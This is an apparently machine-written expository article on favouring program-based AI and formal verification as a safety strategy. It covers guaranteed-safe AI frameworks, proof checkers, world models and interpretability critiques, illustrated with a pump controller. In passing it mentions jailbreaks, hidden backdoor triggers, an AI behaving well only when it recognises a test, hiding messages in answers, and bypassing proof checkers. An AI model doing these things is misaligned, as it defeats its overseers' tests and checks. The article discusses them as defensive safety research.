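# Steering AI development toward program-based architectures as a safety strategy

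## What it means to favour program-based AI

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, long lists of numerical weights that a training process adjusts over many examples until the outputs are right often enough. An end-to-end neural network has no human-written steps between its input and its output, and reading its weights rarely reveals how it reaches a decision. Some researchers and funders in AI safety consider this a bad foundation for powerful systems. They want development to move toward program-based systems, where decisions are made at run time by explicit code that people can read, test and reason about.

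Symbolic AI systems, built from formal rules and if–then statements, led the field decades ago but fell far behind neural networks in the early 2010s, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). Messy concepts such as human language needed enormous rule databases, which were hard to build and slow to search. Neural networks have since become good programmers, so people no longer have to write the rules themselves.

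### One task, done both ways

Take a pump that pushes water through a pipe. An operator sets the motor's speed on a dial from 0 to 100, and the engineers want the motor off whenever the pressure reaches 8 bar.

To build a neural controller, an engineer collects a few thousand records of a skilled operator at work, each pairing a pressure reading and a dial setting with the speed the operator allowed. Training then adjusts the weights of a small network until its outputs are close to the operator's choices. No single weight represents the 8-bar limit. If the operator never let the pressure reach 9 bar, the records contain no example of it, and the network's output at 9 bar depends on how the fitted curve extends beyond the data.

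The program is shorter:

```
def motor_speed(pressure, requested):
    if pressure >= 8:
        return 0
    return requested
```

Four lines settle what happens at 9 bar, or at 900.

The pump is an easy case for a program, because a person can state the rule. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, gives a harder one, deciding whether two laboratory mice are doing a "sniff". An algorithm called NEAR found a readable rule, which counts the behaviour as a sniff if the mice are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations differ only a little. The rule reached an accuracy of 0.87, against 0.89 for a neural network. That is a small loss, but the rule was given distances and accelerations as numbers. A program that started from the video's pixels would have had a much harder task.

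NEAR is an example of program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that satisfies examples or a specification. For the pump, a synthesiser might receive four examples (3 bar and a request for 60 gives 60; 7.5 and 40 gives 40; 8.2 and 60 gives 0; 9 and 100 gives 0) and try longer and longer programs in a small language of comparisons, constants and if-statements until one fits. The number of candidates grows rapidly with length, so newer methods use a neural network to predict which ones to try first. The examples also don't determine the exact threshold, since a program that cuts the motor at 8.1 bar fits all four.

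### What a proof covers

A specification closes that gap. It is a precise, usually mathematical, statement of what a system must or must not do, and for the pump one line is enough to begin with:

```
for every p and r:  if p >= 8 then motor_speed(p, r) = 0
```

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification in every case the model covers. Here the proof has two cases. If p is 8 or more, the first branch runs and returns 0, as the specification requires. If p is less than 8, the specification requires nothing. These cases cover every pressure and request, so the proof is complete.

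A unit test checks single values, while a specification describes a program's behaviour for all valid inputs. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, gives the example of a test that checks whether f(3) equals 5. Even for a pump, testing every possible input is rarely practical. If the pressure and the request are each 32-bit numbers, there are about 18 billion billion combinations, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need more than 500 years.

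The proof guarantees only that the program satisfies this line, and the line has at least two gaps. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it but never pumps any water, so the engineers need a second line requiring the requested speed below 8 bar. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports a handful of specifications with such trivial solutions in a sample of its own that was inspected by hand. The second gap is a broken sensor. Many devices report a failure as a "not a number" value, and in ordinary computer arithmetic the comparison "not a number >= 8" is false. The program would then run the pump at the operator's requested speed without a valid pressure reading, and the proof would still hold.

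The third gap is that the line concerns a motor command, while the engineers care about the pressure in a pipe. To prove that the pressure stays below 9 bar, they must add assumptions, for example that the controller reads the sensor every tenth of a second, that pressure climbs by at most half a bar in that time, and that it stops climbing once the command is 0. In the worst case, the sensor then reads just under 8 bar, and the pressure rises to just under 8.5 before the controller sets the command to 0 at the next reading. A description like this of how the environment responds to actions is called a world model. If a valve slams shut and the pressure jumps by 3 bar, the pipe may burst even though the theorem is still true of the model.

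Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is mechanical. A proof checker is a small trusted program that confirms each step, whoever or whatever wrote it. The checker for one system, MetaMath, takes about 300 lines of Python, according to *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). Even an unreliable neural network can therefore be used to write proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that invented nonsense does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the network has to try again. In practice, checkers can sometimes be bypassed. When Bursuc and colleagues had language models write code and proofs together from a specification, they also screened every answer for known workarounds, such as a keyword that marks a proof as missing but still lets the file through.

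Proofs about real software used to take a great deal of human work. Kleppmann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, where the proof for 8,700 lines of code had taken 20 person-years by 2009. In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* described a proof that took far less. De Moura created Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs together. A general-purpose AI agent had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human guidance, and had proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original at every compression level. The theorem covers inputs under one gigabyte, a limit the agent chose because it was enough to finish the proof.

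### Four designs that share the name

People who favour program-based AI have different designs in mind, and a safety claim that holds for one design can fail for another.

The purest version of program-based AI has no neural network. The chess engine Stockfish played at superhuman level without deep learning until 2020, and Segerie and Gédéon, in *Constructability*, note that it gained more than 700 points on the chess rating scale while its code stayed about the same length. Every move came from code that a person could read, so a reviewer could in principle examine the whole system. It is unclear how far this design can go, and Stockfish now includes a neural network.

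In the next design, a neural network writes the code but plays no part in running it. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres, which had run in production for over a year and recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule runs as ordinary readable code, and the company counted interpretability and predictability among its advantages. Tegmark and Omohundro want the most powerful systems to work the same way, with networks discovering the algorithms and verified code carrying them out. *AI and World Models* (2026) outlines an "Engineer AI" that could only produce things like computer programs, each with a proof for non-AI software to check. The safety claim for this design is about the finished code, so it holds even if the AI that wrote the code is untrustworthy, provided that somebody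 has read the code or a checker has passed a proof about it. A million lines of unexamined code would also fit this design, but would give little assurance of safety.

A third possibility is to keep the neural network and put a checked program between it and the world. If a network requests the speed instead of the operator's dial, the proof above still holds, because it covers every request r. Chaudhuri describes research that verifies learned controllers this way, treating the neural part as something that could output anything and proving the whole system safe for every possible output. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) applies ordinary code checks to AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. One of its examples is a rule that refunds above $50 need approval. In one customer-service benchmark, replacing an older language model with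 a newer one cut the share of runs that broke the rules from 52% to 20%, whereas a check in code can rule out a forbidden action altogether. Such checks could enforce 74% of the requirements in the three benchmarks the paper analyses.

The 74% figure comes from agents with narrowly defined tasks and written rules. Of the 80 agent benchmarks Hong and colleagues reviewed, 85% included no requirement precise enough to verify. Guards also make a network safe only in the respects that someone thought to cover. For example, a guard that limits a pump to 8 bar doesn't stop the network from running the pump badly below that pressure.

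Finally, a neural network can write and run programs as it works. Scientific American describes Program-Aided Language models, which turn a question into Python code, run it and put the result back into words. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a solver for ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks made up of unfamiliar puzzles. A language model writes a program for each puzzle, and the surrounding system runs it, checks it and fixes errors. People can read the individual steps, but the network selects each program while it is working, after any advance review of the system has ended.

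The safety claim is weakest here, and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. A language model alone does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, but one connected to outside memory and a computer can in principle carry out any computation. Rice's theorem then applies, so no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, such as never leaking a password. The paper concludes that nobody can certify or enforce the safety of such an agent after the fact. The theorem concerns procedures that must judge every program correctly, so it does not rule out a system that runs only programs with a proof attached and rejects the rest, including some safe ones, though this does not protect agents that run whatever they write.

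Only the first two designs fully fit the definition of a program-based system, because a network still makes many of the decisions in the others. However, Chaudhuri counts coding agents as a form of program synthesis. By that standard, much of the AI industry is already program-based, so steering it there is unnecessary.

### Who has argued for it

Researchers in provable safety, including Tegmark and Omohundro, want mathematical guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of such proposals that combine a specification, a world model and a verifier. Guarantees of this kind do not strictly require giving up neural networks, but *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most safe-by-design approaches either avoid neural networks or depart heavily from the standard way of training them.

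Advocates of transparent design ask only for systems that people can read and correct. For example, Segerie and Gédéon's "constructability" proposal would have language models build plainly coded AI through reviewable code changes. *ASI Safety*, a textbook chapter on strategies for superintelligent AI, suggests that the company Conjecture's "CoEm" plan may also belong with the safe-by-design proposals.

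Neurosymbolic researchers, who combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs, are the largest group favouring program-based AI, and safety is seldom their only motive. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) recommend the approach for explainability and trustworthiness, but also because they think scaling up neural networks will not produce robust reasoning. If neurosymbolic systems do reason more robustly, they could also have more dangerous capabilities.

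### The strategy as a chain of conditions

Favouring program-based AI as a safety strategy means spending money, talent or political effort on it in the hope that powerful systems end up less dangerous. Four things have to hold together:

1. The program-based system is safer than the neural network that would otherwise do the job.
2. Program-based systems can become capable enough, at a bearable safety cost, meaning the performance, money or time that developers give up by choosing the safer design.
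3. Somebody can steer development toward them.
4. The capability spillover, meaning the general AI progress that the safety-funded research itself causes, is smaller than the safety gain.

The plan fails if any one of the four conditions fails. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold about 24% of the time. The 70% is only illustrative, but the example shows how a plan can look reasonable at every step and still be unlikely to succeed.

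The conditions also affect one another. If developers give up almost nothing by switching to program-based AI, steering is easy, because they will switch in their own interest. If they give up a lot, steering probably takes governments. *ASI Safety* notes that safe-by-design plans accept a large sacrifice and would require international cooperation, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that technical solutions are not enough unless the world adopts them. The best-known reason to expect a large sacrifice is Rich Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge.

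As program-based systems improve, work on them becomes more likely to speed up AI in general. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge that their plan could boost capabilities if it succeeds, though they doubt it would produce anything more powerful than deep learning does.

Work on program-based AI could be worth funding even if it doesn't steer the industry away from neural networks. If neural networks stay dominant, they will go on writing software, and proof checkers can check it. The checks that Hong and colleagues tested can be added to whichever language model a company already uses.

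## Guarantees from a specification, a world model and a verifier

The most ambitious case for program-based AI rests on mathematical proof. In 2024, Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave this line of work a common definition. A "guaranteed safe" AI system comes with a number, usually an upper limit on the chance that it breaks a stated safety rule, and an argument for that number that other people can check. The UK government's Safeguarded AI programme has funded research on this design.

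### What goes into each part and what comes out

The pump controller is a small example with all three parts. Its world model takes the current state of the pipe and an action, and returns what could happen next. At 7.9 bar with the motor running, it returns every pressure up to 8.4 bar. In the formal definition, a world model may return a set of probability distributions instead of one. Engineers can then assign probabilities to events they have statistics for, such as sensor failures, and leave open those they have none for, such as what the operator will request.

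The specification takes a policy (the rule the system uses to choose its actions) and a world model, and returns a score from 0 to 1. For the pump, the score could be the probability that the pressure stays below 9 bar all day.

The verifier takes the same two inputs and calculates the score, or a range that should contain it. The result may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that improves with more computing time. The system qualifies if the result falls within acceptable limits, which Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set by collective deliberation. They also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where engineers can't be exact, the model should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

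In operation, the AI's outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them. Monitoring software compares events with the world model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. A self-driving car needs such a backup because switching off its controller at high speed would be unsafe.

### A bound with numbers in it

Under the assumptions so far, the pressure can never pass 8.5 bar, so a proof puts the chance of reaching 9 at zero. Those assumptions leave out slamming valves and broken sensors. Suppose the engineers add them. In any tenth of a second, a valve slams shut with a probability of at most 4 in 10 billion, and the sensor fails unnoticed with a probability of at most 6 in 10 billion. The verifier can prove that the pressure stays below 8.5 bar unless one of these happens, so the risk in each step is at most 1 in a billion. A day has 864,000 steps:

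```
chance of reaching 9 bar in a day  <=  864,000 × 0.000000001  =  0.000864
```

That is less than 1 in 1,000. Adding the risks is valid even if the failures are related, and the bound holds whatever the operator requests.

The bound is only as good as the engineers' assumptions, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how an error in them spreads. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. For the pump, that gives:

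| Chance per step that the model is wrong | Guarantee for an hour (36,000 steps) | Guarantee for a day (864,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 96.5% | 42.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.6% | 91.7% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.96% | 99.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.996% | 99.9% |

A model that is right 999,999 times in a million supports only a 42% guarantee for a day. The real pump would probably do much better, because many model errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't show that.

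One remedy in the paper is to approve a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Shorter periods don't help by themselves, because twenty-four one-hour guarantees of 96.5% multiply back to 42% over a day. They do help if engineers use each break to compare the model's predictions with what happened and correct the model.

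The verifier can't supply ε either. Somebody has to estimate it from physics or from experience. With experience alone, it takes about 3 billion steps without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in a billion, which is nine and a half years of running this pump.

### Weaker and stronger versions

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

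| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against scientific ones | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
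| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
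| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including full proof |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

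Each column has its own scale, so the entries in a row don't belong together. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The pump's specification is at level 3 and its verifier at level 9. Its world model reaches level 3 if experts have checked the assumptions, and level 4 only if somebody derives figures such as the half-bar rise from physics.

A single system can combine world models of different levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it. An accurate and readable model of a human being would itself amount to a general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest describing a range of things a person might do and proving the system safe for all of them.

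### Why testing does not satisfy them

Testers can find failures, but they can't put a limit on the ones they missed. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A malicious developer could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. They infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This inference is generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles would still pass such a test 37% of the time. It also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them. An advanced AI system could also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

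They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering has since cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers did this without machine-checked proofs, so the comparison strengthens the case for better world models more than the case for verifiers.

The group sees testing as one part of a portfolio and doesn't want to abandon it. But it expects its own approach to take less work with use, because developers could reuse a specification and a verification method for each new system, whereas they have to repeat thorough testing every time.

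### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro had made the stronger claim in 2023 that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Their argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A powerful enough AI may find that way, and a malicious one would use it.

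The theorem shows that a hole exists, but an attacker may have no realistic chance of reaching it. Every password system has such a hole, since somebody could guess the password, and cryptographers accept the risk because the odds are tiny. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. Tegmark and Omohundro's other argument is more convincing. An adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate what people believe, but even a superintelligent one can't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

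They would apply proofs to both software and hardware. Programs would be "proof-carrying code", which supplies on demand a proof that it meets its specification, and chips would run only such code. Secure hardware in laboratories, factories and drones would check each physical action against a set of formal rules before allowing it. A second set of rules, such as a voting procedure, would govern changes to the first. If a terrorist used a powerful AI to try to make and spread a virus, the design software would not design it, the synthesis machine would not make its DNA, and the drones would not take off. These protections would go first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

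All of this depends on hardware that nobody can secretly alter. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors for temperature, pressure, electric fields and so on, and chips that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. For proof-level security, they want a guarantee that the sensors will detect every physically possible attack. They admit that self-destructing parts would also let an attacker disable a device.

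Their paper extends these promises to an AI that provably "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". A chip can check whether a program has a valid proof, but a person first has to define lying mathematically. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave the specification to humans, with help from AI, and recommend starting with easier targets, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials.

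### A neural network can be the controlled system

Tegmark and Omohundro want deployed systems to run on verified code because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They call this view controversial, and the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't depend on it. Their framework allows the core AI to be built in any way. If the verifier and the world model together establish that its outputs meet the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI. Somebody who wants guarantees could therefore fund verifiers without changing how the networks are built.

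*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a proof of this kind for an AI agent's framework, the ordinary software that turns a language model's output into actions such as sending data or changing a file. Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and it covers any action the AI might choose, just as the pump's proof covers every request. It uses a simplified machine whose every step obeys the safety policy, and shows that each step of the real software matches a permitted step of that machine. No sequence of actions can therefore make the software produce a forbidden effect, whatever the AI's training, abilities or intentions.

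Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework. They had language models write the specification and the proof, with an information barrier meant to keep the models from writing specifications that the code would satisfy trivially. The theorem assumes that every outside effect passes through the framework. A bug in Python, the operating system or the hardware could let an effect bypass it, and Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The method also can't establish that the AI tells the truth, because truthfulness depends on what a message means.

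A proof that holds for every possible network can't show that the controller does its job, because it also holds for a network that keeps the pump off all night. If the controller were a readable program, the engineers could more easily also prove that the town's tank will be full by morning.

The same problem appears in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents' plans, reports that in one customer-transaction benchmark, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe, completed tasks.

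Programs are also easier to combine. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a method that converts AI-written robot programs into simple state machines, checks them against safety rules, and can then prove, under stated assumptions, that combinations of verified programs obey the rules too. Neural networks are already hard to verify because of their size. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model of a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that treating its rounded numbers as exact makes the task easier but the conclusions irrelevant.

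Some skills may never fit into a verifiable program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket's steering but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother. A good policy can also be far more complicated than the world it acts in. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than any strategy for playing it well. In many fields it may therefore be easier to write the world model as a program and leave the controller as a network. Someone who favours program-based AI for its guarantees has at least as much reason to fund readable world models as readable controllers.

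### Harm is hard to write down

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's co-authors, names Hatfield-Dodds's talk and Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification as the two most substantive critiques.

Critics doubt that anyone can state safety precisely enough to prove it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler substitute for "harm" may work until a capable system optimises against it and finds cases where it differs from actual harm.

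Their appendix gives a starting definition of harm. Each outcome gets a value from 0 to 1, and the situation has a default value. An event causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the pump controller cuts off a street's water overnight, and this outcome has a value of 0.6, compared with 0.9 for a normal night and 0.1 for a burst pipe. The default is 0.9. If the street would otherwise have had a normal night, the cutoff did harm. If the pipe would otherwise have burst, the cutoff did no harm, even though 0.6 is below the default. The arithmetic is easy, but someone first has to choose the values, the default and the alternatives, and disagreements will mostly be about those choices.

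Proponents reply that engineers rarely need a general definition. They can list the states that a particular system must not enter and deal with its performance separately. They can require even less if a simple backup controller is available. The verifier then checks only that the system stays in states from which the backup could still rescue it, which may mean checking just two steps ahead. Other approaches to AI safety also have a gap between what people intend and what they specify, but outsiders can at least inspect a written specification.

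This works best for requirements that are small and stable. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, speed limits, the bounds of a robot's workspace and geofences that keep a machine inside a set area are easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction. AI can draft formal specifications, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that translations from ordinary language into formal rules usually have correct syntax and much less often the right meaning, so a proof based on them risks giving false assurance. The most mature technique in the survey, and the only one with demonstrated production use, is run-time monitoring, which guarantees safety only for the next step or a short period.

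The reply concedes that guaranteed safe AI isn't a promising way to build a safe chatbot, because natural language is too open a domain.

### The physical world is hard to model

Dickson's central objection, as the reply quotes it, is that any guarantee will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework only moves the problem, because developers have to show that their world model is accurate instead of showing that the AI is safe. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA machine, which must prove that a sequence is harmless before making it. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and he estimates that such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

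The reply distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that puts the temperature below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact, and it is enough to prove that a part that melts at 60 degrees won't melt. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that could happen and probably some things that couldn't. It also removes the need to measure the starting conditions completely, which was another of Dickson's objections.

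For DNA, the reply proposes comparing every protein that a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could help the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. This conservative test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

The proposal replaces a simulation of the whole body with a finite list of checks, though its author admits that it is too hard for current capabilities. It covers only one kind of harm. A test for viral entry would miss the bacterial toxins that kill cells by punching holes in their surface. Every overapproximation has this weakness, because someone has to know that it leaves nothing out.

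A model can also be too cautious to be useful. If the pump's engineers allowed for pressure jumps of any size, their model would be sound, but no controller could pass verification. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a critic who calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. Another commenter asks how anyone could soundly overapproximate human psychology.

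Under this approach, an AI capable of manipulating people would not interact with them directly and would work only on problems with checkable answers. If the verifier also confirms that an answer is the only correct one, the AI can either give it or refuse, so it cannot hide a message in its choice of answer. The approach suits power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well, but it excludes much of what companies now sell AI for.

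Research since 2025 has made the disagreement more precise but hasn't settled it. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates.

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a person declares the rules of a world, an AI writes them as code, and a checker confirms that the code reproduces the rules exactly. When an agent plans with this code, the simulation adds no error of its own. Any remaining error comes from the declared rules or from the step that turns raw perception into symbols. This method is nearly a complete solution for a board game but leaves most of the difficulty unsolved for a hospital.

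Learned models might help where nobody can state the rules. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model and a symbolic summary of it together, and cites research in which such a summary's error can be measured. A trustworthy measurement of that error would help supply the ε that the pump's engineers lack, but the paper presents the full combination as a vision for future systems.

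### A proof describes a machine that someone still has to build

Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers proved that its onboard software would behave as designed. Dickson notes that nobody proved anything about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues more generally that a proof about the real world may fail because people are wrong about how the world works, so proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle.

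The framework's defenders accept that the guarantee is conditional. They argue that any plan for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model states them explicitly so others can challenge them. This shows that guaranteed safe AI is no worse off than its rivals in this respect, but not that its assumptions are good enough to support a useful numerical guarantee.

Monitoring is their practical safeguard. The reply describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in a simulation that modeled the bat's soft rubber as three springs. Nobody certified how far the springs differ from real rubber, but a monitor could detect a growing difference and switch to a backup. The guarantee applies as long as its assumptions hold, and the monitor checks whether they do. This answers the objection, from the critic who finds sound approximations laughable, that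 monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof, with no defects or secret changes. The reply suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant chips, which would mean trusting the chip's makers instead. Moon and Varshney write that users of their own system must still trust, among other things, the safety policy, the assumption that no effect bypasses the framework, and Dafny itself.

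*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no sound verification system can certify every safe case, however much computing power it has, because some cases contain more information than the system can handle. As with Rice's theorem, engineers can respond by building only systems their tools can verify, which is one more reason to prefer short programs.

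### Whether the tools will arrive in time

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will help much with world models and specifications, which he considers the hardest parts. He also argues that a plan that needs superintelligence to work would come too late. According to the reply, AI assistants should speed up modelling as they already speed up programming, for instance by proposing rules and producing surprising counterexamples for human experts to judge.

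Both sides were right to expect progress on proofs. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, predicts that coding agents will make proofs practical for much more of the infrastructure around AI, such as the software that confines an agent to approved systems. Progress on specifications has been slower. AI-written specifications still often fail to mean what people intended, so each one needs a human reader who understands both the mathematics and the system it describes, such as a pump.

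## Whether an explicit program is easier to trust than a neural network

Most programs will never come with a proof. The argument for preferring them anyway is that people can inspect and repair them. An engineer can read all four lines of the pump controller, for example. If the town switches to weaker pipes, she can change the 8 to a 6 and leave the rest of the program alone. She can test the pressure check on its own before anyone connects it to a motor. If the supplier's version includes remote control over the internet and she doesn't want it, she can delete that function.

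She can't do any of this with the network that learned from the operator's records. To lower its limit, she has to change the records and retrain it, and it may then also behave differently at 3 bar. The network has no separate pressure check for her to test. She can train it to stop showing an unwanted ability, but she will have trouble finding out whether the ability is still there.

### Four properties that come apart

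A program is readable if a person can follow its steps, predictable if she can tell beforehand what it will do in a new situation, editable if she can change one behaviour without changing the others, and provable if someone can prove useful theorems about it. Because the pump controller has all four properties, it is easy to treat them as one, called transparency. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) similarly argues that the word "interpretable" covers several different and sometimes conflicting aims. It also questions the common assertion that linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep networks are not.

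Here is a program that is readable and hard to predict:

```
x = 4 * x * (1 - x)
```

Running that line forty times from 0.3 and forty times from 0.300000001 will usually give unrelated results, because each repetition roughly doubles the gap between the two values. Even someone who understands the line perfectly has to run it to find out the result.

A program can also be predictable but unreadable. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020), a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, mentions a tool that rewrites any JavaScript program using only six punctuation marks. The new version behaves the same, so any theorem about the original's behaviour still holds, but no reviewer could follow the code.

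How easily a program can be edited safely depends on how its code is organised. In a controller with a million lines, the 8-bar limit may appear in forty places, and an engineer who changes only thirty-nine of them has probably made the system more dangerous. A system's properties can also be proved even if people can't read it, since PocketFlow's guarantee holds whatever network is inside. Being able to predict what a system will do in unfamiliar situations probably matters most for safety, and reading its code is one way to do that.

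### What the names in a program refer to

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, disputed the idea that programs are readable. His example is a small causal diagram of the kind associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The words make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them. The model gives the same answers if random strings replace "rain" and "sprinkler", and the same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.

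For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, which a label doesn't do. A programmer can call a variable "tree", but checking that it reliably tracks trees is as hard as checking that a neuron in a network does.

The pump can go wrong in this way. Suppose it wrecks itself if it runs while the valve on its supply pipe is shut, so the engineers add a condition:

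```
def motor_speed(pressure, requested, supply_open):
    if pressure >= 8 or not supply_open:
        return 0
    return requested
```

Most reviewers would approve this at a glance. But elsewhere in the software, `supply_open` is set to the last command the controller sent to the valve, and nothing measures the valve's actual position. If the valve sticks shut after a command to open, `supply_open` is true, the pressure is low because no water is coming through, and the motor runs dry.

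Comparing the variable with past records might not expose the problem. Suppose the valve was shut in 200 of 10,000 readings, 190 times on command and 10 times because it had stuck. The variable is wrong only in those 10 readings, so it matches the valve 99.9% of the time, but the rule misses one in twenty of the cases it exists for. If the variable were named `x7`, the program would behave identically, but the reviewer would have asked what `x7` was. Wentworth even suggests that people are lucky deep learning is winning, because nobody looks at unlabelled neurons and imagines they understand them.

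One commenter thinks the post's title is too strong. If a probabilistic program needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand, but if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, nobody understands either. The commenter would have accepted the weaker claim that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

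People can also trace where the names in ordinary software come from. "Season" probably comes from a calendar. An engineer who distrusts `supply_open` can search for the line that sets it, see the mistake and connect a position sensor. Even if every name were replaced with a random string, the code above would still show that the requested speed has no influence on whether the motor cuts out. It is usually much harder to work out from a network's weights which inputs can't affect a decision.

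These replies work best when a person chose the variables. Researchers chose the inputs to the mouse rule in Chaudhuri's survey. If a synthesiser had invented a thousand variables instead, someone would have had to work out what each one meant, much as interpretability researchers now do with neurons. Wentworth's objection is therefore much stronger against large learned programs than against small or hand-written ones, and a program-based system that rivals today's networks would probably need many learned parts.

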